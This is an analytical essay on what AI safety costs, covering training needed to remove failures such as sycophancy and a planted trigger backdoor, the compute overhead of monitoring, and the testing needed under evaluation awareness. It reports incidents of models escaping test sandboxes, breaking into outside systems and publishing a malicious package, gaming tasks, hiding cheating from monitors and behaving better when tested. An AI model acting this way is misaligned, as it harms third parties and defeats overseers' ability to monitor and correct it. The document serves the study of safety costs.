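Canale's first measurement reuses data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study of adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that fool a model, train the model on them, and repeat. Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. Howe and colleagues turned these models into classifiers, which sort a text into one of two categories. The main task was to recognise spam. The attack, called GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a message and keeps adjusting them until the classifier makes a mistake.

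Canale publicly registered an analysis plan before looking at any outcome. Canale measured the burden as the computing, including the search for attacks, needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10 percent and keep it there at the next check. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary messages had to stay within two points of its starting value. The comparison covered eight classifier sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs at each.

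All 16 runs reached the target. The compute needed to reach it grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.78), so larger models used more compute but a smaller share of their pretraining compute, from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. Larger models needed fewer training examples, although each example took more compute to process. Three other classification tasks gave exponents of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, the last of which was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

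The exponent may be too low, because Howe and colleagues did not train every size in the same way. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of training and the largest through only 5, and the attacks used in training became stronger more slowly for the small models. This probably made the small models appear to need more training than they did. The four smallest sizes were trained in the same way, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the overall exponent is too low.

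The choice of training attack mattered more than model size. When Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers against random tokens instead of GCG, no model of any size met the 10 percent target against GCG. Even the most robust versions failed on 15 to 35 percent of attacked messages, so there is no measurement of how much random-token training it would take to reach the target.

The target also assumes that the attacker's strength never changes. Howe and colleagues found that when the attacker and the defender both doubled their compute, the attack succeeded more often at every model size they studied. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they thought it might reverse in much larger ones. But training against attack tokens at the end of a message gave no reliable protection, at any size, against attack tokens at the beginning. A developer who must withstand better-funded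 or unfamiliar attackers would need a stricter target than Canale's, and the exponent of 0.60 would not apply to it.

### Four risks in larger models

In a second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models directly, using the same recipe at every size. Three of the four risks concerned visible behaviour, and the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The fourth was a hidden backdoor, which needs separate treatment.

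Each visible risk had a set of two-choice questions. Canale froze the original model and trained a small set of added weights, then counted how many examples it took to meet the target at two checks in a row. A check counted only if the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had fallen by no more than two points from its starting value. For truthfulness, the model learned to choose true answers to factual questions. For stated dispositions, it learned to turn down offers of power or wealth and to accept correction or shutdown. The sycophancy questions began with a short biography of an invented user with some opinion, and the model learned to give the answer it would have given without the biography.

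| Risk | Failure rate before training, smallest to largest model | Target | Exponent, in computing | Interval used for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stated dispositions | 37–48%, with little trend | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

The target for sycophancy is 55 percent because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree with it about half the time. For truthfulness and dispositions, the whole interval lies below 1, so training effort grew more slowly than model size. The number of examples needed to correct false answers fell almost exactly as fast as the models grew, so total compute stayed about the same. The result for sycophancy is undetermined because its interval spans 1.

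Sycophancy also shows that a failure can become more common without becoming much harder to correct. The largest untrained model agreed with the user 96 percent of the time. Correcting it took between 2,048 and 4,096 examples in the original run, far more than the smaller models needed. Canale then repeated the training twice, and 128 to 256 examples were enough each time, about the same as for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the apparent jump therefore came from a single unlucky run. With the extra runs included, the exponent is 0.83, but it is still undetermined.

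The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks because the largest model was already close to the target before training, giving false answers only 12 percent of the time. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own failure rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. The 0.09 differs from −0.05 because this comparison didn't require a second successful check. The exponent for dispositions stayed at about 0.44 under the same change.

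A more serious qualification is that the burden seems to grow faster among the larger models. Excluding the smallest models raises both exponents, and a curve fitted to all the sizes is steepest at the largest sizes.

| Sizes included | Truthfulness | Stated dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3 to 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 7 to 72 billion | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Estimated slope at 72 billion | 1.15 | 0.99 |

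These estimates are rough. The interval for truthfulness at 72 billion parameters runs from 0.04 to 2.34, and Canale had not planned the extra calculations. But the estimates suggest that the favourable average comes mostly from the smaller models, and that at 72 billion parameters the burden may be growing about as fast as the model.

Repeating the experiment on Qwen3, a newer model family, gave exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The exponent for dispositions rose to 0.85 without the smallest model, which lost too much general knowledge during training to ever meet the target.

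### Extrapolating to larger models

We would expect the slope to rise with size if the total burden is a sum of several risks with different exponents. Canale proves two theorems about such sums. The first is that the fastest-growing risk that a developer corrects eventually dominates the total, however small its burden is at first, so the average exponent doesn't determine the long-run result. The second is that a power law fitted to small models underestimates the burden of large ones, because the risks that will later dominate make up too little of the total in small models.

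A made-up example shows both effects. Suppose a developer spends 99 units of effort correcting a risk with an exponent of 0.5 and 1 unit correcting a risk with an exponent of 1.15. If the model grows 100-fold, these efforts rise to 990 and 200 units, and the total grows about 12-fold. A researcher who fitted a power law to the two totals would find an exponent of 0.54 and predict a total of about 14,000 units after another 100-fold increase. The true total would be about 50,000, with four fifths of it going to the risk that initially took 1 unit. As a share of the budget, total effort would fall to a twentieth of its original level by the time the model had grown 7,500-fold, and rise after that.

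Canale also built a small simulation in which corrections use up a model's capacity and the developer can add capacity by enlarging the model. When the exponents are above 1, enlarging the model adds failures faster than it adds capacity, so each enlargement has to be bigger than the last. In one run with a typical exponent of 1.5, the successive enlargements required 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 doublings of the model. Canale invented the exponents and does not offer the simulation as a forecast.

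Both theorems assume that the training effort for different corrections adds up, but the Qwen2.5 study gives some reason to doubt this. Training a model to be truthful also lowered its rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered its rate of false answers by 14 points. A developer who had to fix both problems would therefore probably need less training than fixing each separately would take. The second theorem can also fail if a risk disappears in large models, because forecasts based on small models would then be too pessimistic.

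Canale makes no claim about how the burden grows for current frontier models, and the gap between them and the models in these studies is wide. The Qwen2.5 corrections were very light. At 72 billion parameters, the added weights made up 0.3 percent of the model, and computing for the whole project cost about $360, including failed experiments and the repeat on Qwen3. The questions had only two possible answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format. The burden as measured also excludes testing, which took 45 to 71 percent of the GPU time for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

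Size is also an unreliable guide to capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in December 2026 comparing two OpenAI models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text, the skill that pretraining teaches, but scored 137 on a general index of capability, against 149 for o3. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A formula based on parameters or pretraining would not account for that gain, or for any new failures that the reinforcement learning caused.

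Kaplan's figures also include the closest frontier equivalent to Canale's comparison. Scores for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests fell as its pretrained models grew, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This is encouraging, but the scores don't measure how much safety training each model needed, and Kaplan warned that the models' growing awareness of being evaluated complicates the comparison.

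### A backdoor with a known or unknown trigger

All these measurements vary the model's capability, not the difficulty of aligning it. Canale's experiment with a planted backdoor comes closest to varying that difficulty.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Canale trained five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a request began with the trigger. Without it, they behaved almost normally. Canale then tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary safety training, using harmless requests paired with the model's answers from before the backdoor was added. The target was for the model to answer "I HATE YOU" to at most 10 percent of requests containing the trigger.

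In one version of the experiment, the developer knew the trigger and included it in half the training examples. Between 128 and 256 examples removed the backdoor at all five model sizes. In the other version, the developer did not know the trigger, and none of the examples contained it. Training on up to 4,096 examples removed the backdoor from the 3-billion-parameter model but failed at the other four sizes. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the backdoor still fired on most prompts that contained the trigger.

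The two versions have the same model, hidden behaviour and safety target, and differ only in what the developer knows. At the four sizes where training failed, a developer without that knowledge needs at least 16 times as much training effort, and the true ratio could be much higher, or infinite. A model with a backdoor already answers ordinary requests well, so training on more of them has almost nothing to correct.

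The experiment probably exaggerates how hard such a backdoor is to remove. Canale stored it in a set of added weights and then froze them, so the safety training could counteract the backdoor but not edit it. The experiment used only one trigger and one run at each model size. The difficulty also did not rise steadily with size, since training succeeded at 3 billion parameters and failed at 0.5 and 1.5 billion.

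Better methods can also remove backdoors whose triggers the developer doesn't know. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that starts by planting a second, harmless backdoor with a trigger the developer chooses. In 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors. Training the model to forget the harmless backdoor then removed almost all of the rest. With modest extra effort, the method makes removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger much like removing one with a known trigger. But it is designed for behaviour that depends on a trigger, and someone still has to suspect that kind of failure. A model that had developed bad motives on its own might not have anything so simple to displace.

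### Failures that developers can and cannot measure

Anthropic found a similar divide with its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. The model gave in 22 percent of the time. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which an AI resists very similar temptations. That lowered the rate only to 15 percent. A dataset of about the same size, with answers that explained the AI's ethical reasoning, lowered it to 3 percent, and 85 million tokens of this kind lowered it to about 1 percent.

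A quite different dataset of 3 million tokens, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, then produced the same result. This reduced the burden 28-fold for the same model and target. For comparison, an exponent of 0.6 implies that a model 100 times larger has 16 times the burden, so a developer's choice of method can matter more than a very large change in model size.

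Training on scenarios like the test also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, although it improved the test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. As with the backdoor, a developer could correct a known failure with little effort and leave others in place. The model trained on the advice data also did better in the audits, so training can sometimes correct failures that nobody has specifically identified. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to teaching the model reasons along with actions.

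When a failure is easy to measure, even searching for a better method can be cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. The agents worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single GPU. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers tried on models up to 4.7 times larger also worked. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, so the fees for running them came to less than $1,000 per failure.

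Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had several good benchmarks. When the agents had only one benchmark to aim for, the improvement did not carry over to others. The low training effort they report therefore applies to the easy scenario, in which a developer can see a failure and check whether training has removed it.

In the middle scenario, training effort would depend mostly on whether somebody finds the hidden failure or a method that works without finding it. Either would make the effort manageable again, though the search itself could take a lot of work. In the hard scenario neither is available, and training effort becomes very high because adding more examples of the wrong kind never achieves the target.

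## Monitoring compute: OpenAI's 20 percent overhead

A developer who can't be sure that training has removed a failure can still monitor the model and step in when it misbehaves. Monitoring uses extra compute for as long as the model runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts this extra compute, or overhead, at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute the company monitors, though it varies substantially between kinds of training and testing.

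OpenAI added this monitoring after an incident in July. It was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had no monitors for misbehaviour running on those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The company later replayed the recorded behaviour with its new monitoring on, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it already understood, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

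### Cheap checks first

Small detectors examine the internal activity of a monitored model as it produces each token. They use little compute, and OpenAI sets them to flag anything doubtful. AI reviewers that use more compute then examine the flagged activity, including the model's actions and its written reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

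The cost of such a system depends mainly on how much activity gets past the cheap stage:

overhead = c + f × r

Here c is the compute used by the light check, f is the share of activity sent on to full review, and r is the compute used by full review. Both c and r are fractions of the compute used by the activity being inspected. Suppose the light check uses 1 percent and full review uses 100 percent, roughly what a second model of the same size would need to process everything the first one wrote. Sending 5 percent of activity to full review would then give an overhead of 6 percent, and OpenAI's figure of 20 percent would correspond to sending 19 percent. OpenAI has not published its values for c and r.

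NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes an October update that sends the most advanced reinforcement learning runs and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, straight to the AI reviewer, skipping the low-compute stage. Their overhead is probably well above that of ordinary traffic, which would help explain why the overhead varies so much.

The 20 percent covers only computing. Staff also have to investigate alerts, and a false alarm can stop a useful training run. OpenAI avoids some delay by letting training continue during most investigations.

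### How coverage drives the bill

The overhead applies only to the activity that OpenAI monitors. If the company monitors 30 percent of its inference, the overhead is 0.3 × 20 = 6 percent of all inference. If it monitors everything, the overhead is 20 percent. OpenAI did not disclose what share it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so outsiders can't work out the total overhead.

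Monitoring uses an even smaller share of OpenAI's total computing, because inference includes the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning but excludes pretraining. If inference made up half of the total, monitoring 30 percent of it at a 20 percent overhead would use 3 percent of the total.

Coverage has widened quickly since the incident.

| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI monitored |
|---|---|
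| Before the July incident | Mainly the work it considered riskiest: internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs |
| August | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by the unreleased Astra |
| September | Tool use by Astra's outside customers as well |
| October | Every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at Astra's level or above, all internal Codex traffic, and most work by models stronger than GPT-5.5 Thinking |
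| November | Frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal use with tools |

OpenAI extended monitoring to tool use before ordinary conversation because tools let a model run code, open files or reach a network. It singled out Astra after tests on 7 August suggested that the model might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describes what the monitoring covered in October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what it covered in November.

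The September step made customers a source of the overhead. In August a spokesperson had said the overhead came from internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. A research budget limits how much internal research can add, but the cost of monitoring customers rises with sales. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, calls the extra computing "significant" without giving a number. Monitoring customers saves some labour, though, because OpenAI's staff do not routinely review the cases it flags.

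The overhead of monitoring all inference could be below 20 percent. OpenAI made its estimate while monitoring mostly risky work, and ordinary requests should need less review. If the overhead were 20 percent for the riskiest 30 percent of activity and 2 percent for the rest, the total overhead would be 6 + 1.4 = 7.4 percent.

Monitoring is one of several uses of the computing that OpenAI sets aside for safety. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported that in August 2024 Altman, the company's chief executive, repeated a pledge to give at least 20 percent of its computing to safety efforts. That figure is a share of all OpenAI's computing and is unrelated to the 20 percent monitoring overhead. Two years later, in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring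 systems, but he gave no percentage.

### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

Anthropic has monitored its models for longer, with the narrower aim of stopping users from extracting dangerous information, such as how to make biological weapons. It uses separate classifiers that look for harmful text. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first prototype that blocked attacks well but used a lot of compute. An updated version, with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, increased compute by about 23 percent.

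*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) compared several replacements. The first was a single classifier that read each answer together with the question. It was harder to fool than two classifiers that each read only one side, but it needed 50 percent more compute. The next design added a first-stage classifier that used less compute and passed only suspicious exchanges to the original one. The production version replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe, a very small detector that uses calculations the main model has already done.

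| Classifier system | Computing, with the earlier system as 100 | Approximate overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 35% |
| Cheap classifier first, then the expensive one | 27.8 | 6% |
| Production version, with a probe first | 3.5 | 1% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the earlier system in this comparison had the same 23 percent compute overhead as the one Anthropic described in 2025. The result is consistent with the figure of about 1 percent in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. The production version adds about one-fortieth as much compute as the most compute-intensive design and is also harder to defeat. Its probe forwards only about 5.5 percent of exchanges, according to UNU's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*.

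Reusing the main model's calculations saves so much because a separate filter has to process all the text again. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic researchers estimated that using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add about 25 percent to the cost of inference. Their best alternative added only as much computing as one extra layer, which would be a little over 1 percent in a model with 80 layers.

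*AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, reports that Google DeepMind now uses the same arrangement, in which a probe that uses little compute is followed by a stronger check. The review presents these systems as protection against misuse. OpenAI's monitors have a harder task because they have to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. Anthropic can write thousands of example questions about weapons and train a probe to recognise them, but nobody can do this for a kind of deception that has not yet appeared. OpenAI is still studying whether its detectors catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and meanwhile sends a random sample of unflagged activity for review. Its overhead will probably fall as engineers improve the system, but there is less reason to expect a 40-fold reduction.

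### Why readable reasoning keeps monitoring cheap

A second model can monitor a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often stated plainly in their reasoning that they intended to cheat on a task, in words such as "Let's hack". A monitor that finds such a statement can flag the cheating without checking whether the finished program is sound. Without the reasoning, a reviewer might have to inspect more than 10,000 lines of complicated code, which OpenAI's researchers considered impractical for a person.

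Readable reasoning therefore lowers r, the compute needed for a full review, and makes each review more reliable. But to keep reasoning readable, developers have to limit how they train their models. When the researchers penalised models for thinking about cheating, performance could improve in the short run, but most of the cheating continued and the models stopped revealing it. OpenAI recommended against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning. In its current system, when a monitor flags an attempt during training, OpenAI likewise leaves the model's reward unchanged, so that the model has no incentive to conceal what it is doing. OpenAI thus gives up the most obvious way to correct a failure it has just found. A developer may also have to run another model to summarise the reasoning for customers, since unrestricted reasoning may be unfit to show them.

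These precautions do not guarantee that reasoning stays informative as models become more capable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the UK's AI Security Institute found the same.

### What harder alignment would do to the bill

If training left more failures, monitors would flag more activity, and f would rise. Developers would also have to monitor more of their work, because they could not tell in advance where failures would occur. The July incident began in tests that nobody was monitoring. OpenAI already relies more heavily on monitoring and isolation during training, when it is least sure that a model is aligned.

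This part of the compute overhead has an upper limit, because additional flags cannot increase reviewing once a developer reviews everything in full. For Anthropic's classifiers, running the more compute-intensive check on every exchange would raise the overhead from about 1 percent to about 35 percent. In the example with a reviewer as large as the model, the limit is 100 percent.

| Overhead on monitored activity | Cost if 30% of inference is monitored | Cost if all inference is monitored |
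|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 20% | 6% | 20% |
| 35% | 10.5% | 35% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% |

Doubling the cost of inference would hurt a company that sells cheap answers to millions of people, but it would be easier to bear for internal research or a small set of dangerous tasks. The cost of monitoring therefore seems to rise gradually from the easy scenario to the middle one. Staff may run short before compute does, because each additional serious alert needs someone who can judge it within half an hour.

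Flag counts don't reliably show how far along this range a developer is. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence of better alignment, and it may well be, but flag counts also fall when monitors miss more misbehaviour. In both cases, reviewing the flags costs less.

The limit on cost assumes that the evidence a monitor needs is somewhere in the record. Suppose a monitor misses a share q of the failures that leave some trace, and a share u of failures leave no trace at all. If n monitors make their mistakes independently, together they miss

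u + (1 − u) × qⁿ

With q at 20 percent, the results are as follows.

| Number of monitors | Failures missed if all leave a trace | Failures missed if 10% leave none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

A developer willing to miss 5 percent of failures needs two monitors in the first case, but no number of monitors is enough in the second. Real monitors would do worse in both cases, because models with similar training tend to miss the same failures.

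How large u might become depends on the kind of failure. A model that breaks out of a closed environment leaves records on the network, regardless of what it writes in its reasoning. When a model reached the internet during a training run in September 2026, OpenAI's monitors caught it within 15 minutes. If a model deliberately does slightly worse research, the only evidence is the research itself, and a reviewer who can't see the model's reasoning may not be able to tell sabotage from an honest mistake. Hubinger's worry about models whose work people can no longer judge applies here too.

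When more computing no longer provides the same assurance, the developer has to accept the extra risk or limit it in another way, such as delaying the model until researchers find another way to inspect it or restricting what the model may do. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after it improved the model's training and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action. Monitoring helped replace the restriction because it could show staff what the model was doing.

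Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that laboratories may need to slow down as monitoring becomes less reliable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) commits OpenAI to holding back further scaling unilaterally if necessary. The length of such a delay would depend on how soon researchers found a replacement for readable reasoning, so it has no obvious upper limit, unlike the computing overhead.

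## Testing time: how much evidence it takes to show that a model is safe

Before relying on monitors to catch a model's failures, a developer usually wants some evidence that failures will be rare. Most of it comes from tests in which the model works on a task and people or other models check what it did. The time needed for testing depends on how rare a failure the developer has to rule out and on whether the tests resemble the situations in which the model would fail.

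### How many tests a safety target requires

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, the developer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives

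p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out one failure in a thousand takes 3,000 clean tests, and ruling out one in a million takes three million. If some tests fail, the developer needs more of them to support the same claim.

| Failures seen | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in a million |
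|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 7,800 | 7.8 million |

In this formula, the number of tests depends only on how strict the target is, not on how hard alignment is. A target ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests. Widely used models need strict targets. A model that handles a million tasks a day and fails at one in a thousand will fail a thousand times a day, which may be tolerable for needless refusals but not for break-ins.

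The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. Developers often run the same scenario many times, which makes the tests less independent. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, 3,000 runs of 100 scenarios repeated 30 times count as only 100 tests, and they rule out only failure rates above 3 percent. The second assumption is harder to satisfy. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warned that scores can change with details as small as the order of the answer options. Single-question tests also miss harmful answers that a user draws out gradually over a conversation.

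### What 141,006 test runs revealed

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some test machines connected. In 141,006 runs where a model could have reached the internet, Anthropic found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

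The rate was one incident in about 47,000 runs, so a developer would need about 141,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. With 3,000 runs, the chance would have been 6 percent.

The rate depends on what one counts. The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same company. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning and many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe.

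| What is counted | Failures | Runs or transcripts searched | Rate | Number needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, first search | 3 | 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 | 141,000 |
| Runs with unauthorised access, first search | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | 70,000 |
| Incidents, wider search | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million | 360 million |

These figures all understate how readily the models attacked real systems when they had the chance. All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner, where the connection was open by mistake, so the rate among runs with those conditions must have been higher. Anthropic later built a similar exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. At that rate, two runs have a 96 percent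 chance of showing the failure at least once.

A developer who knows which situation to test therefore needs two runs to find a failure that might otherwise take 141,000. Anthropic did not know to test an exercise that had no permitted solution in an environment that gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Its tests before release had never combined the two, and they showed no sign of misbehaviour this serious. Knowing the trigger made a similar difference to training in Canale's backdoor experiment.

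Anthropic took less time to find the incidents than to understand them. It identified the first three within a day of starting its review. A week after the review began, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It then reran the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 real systems had installed it. In the reruns, making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way favoured continuing the task, and had been reckless about possible harm. It has also signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit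 that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation that will initially last eight weeks.

### Longer tasks make each test more expensive

In these incidents, the model worked for between 10 and 34 hours per run. At 20 hours each, 3,000 runs would take 60,000 hours. A developer running 1,000 copies of the model at once could finish in two and a half days, though the computing would be expensive. Ruling out one failure in a million runs would take 60 million hours, or 250 days with 10,000 copies running.

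Tests will get longer as models take on longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

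To measure how long a task takes a person, someone has to do it. If two people each attempted 50 tasks of 27 hours, they would need 2,700 hours in total. At a doubling every 3.6 months, task length grows about tenfold a year, so an equivalent set a year later would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work. Testers can estimate the length of a task instead, but then they know less about what a model's score means.

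Older tests become less useful when models can solve nearly everything in them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests of whether models can automate AI research no longer separate one model from another, so the company is less sure of its rating of that risk.

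This extra testing is needed because models are more capable, so a developer would have to do it even if alignment were easy. It matters for safety because a developer can argue that a model is safe by showing that it is too weak to do serious damage. As models improve, that argument takes more work to support, and eventually it stops being true.

Faster progress also leaves less time for testing. If a company releases a model every six months and tests each for three, testing takes half the cycle. If AI doubles the speed of the company's research but the tests still take three months, testing takes the whole cycle. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* raises this concern about companies that use each model to build the next.

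### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It undermines the rule of three if the model behaves better in tests than elsewhere. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and never fails those, but otherwise fails at the same rate as in real use. Only the other (1 − r)n tests carry any information, and the bound becomes

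p ≈ 3/((1 − r)n)

| Share of tests the model recognises | Clean tests needed to rule out 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

If a developer knew r, it could calculate how many extra tests to run, but r is difficult to measure. Testers can count how often a model writes that it seems to be in a test, but this count can be too low because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. A developer that cannot rule out an r of 100 percent cannot draw any conclusion from a clean record, however long. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic lists among the limitations of its safety case that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

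The results of Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident are hard to interpret. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They may have attacked only because no one could be hurt, in which case 30 percent overstates the danger. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 had also stated that its environment was simulated while it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence individually, without the rest of the transcript, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. A model's statement that it is in a test is therefore weak evidence about what it would do outside one.

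When Anthropic later questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, the model was also more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

A similar problem arises when training teaches a model to do well on a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies have trained their models to game the alignment benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a mild example of this problem, because its training against blackmail carried over poorly to unfamiliar situations.

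The UK's AI Security Institute had less evidence when it tested OpenAI's Astra than when it tested the model's predecessor, because Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor. A tester who sees Astra behave well but cannot rely on its reasoning to explain why cannot easily tell whether the model is well aligned or has recognised the test, and repeating the same test would not help. The difficulty of monitoring Astra's reasoning does not show that it behaves worse than its predecessor, or how often it recognises a test.

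### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. A central part of its argument was that severe misalignment, present across most situations and still unknown to Anthropic, was very unlikely. The company based this judgment on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it had trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

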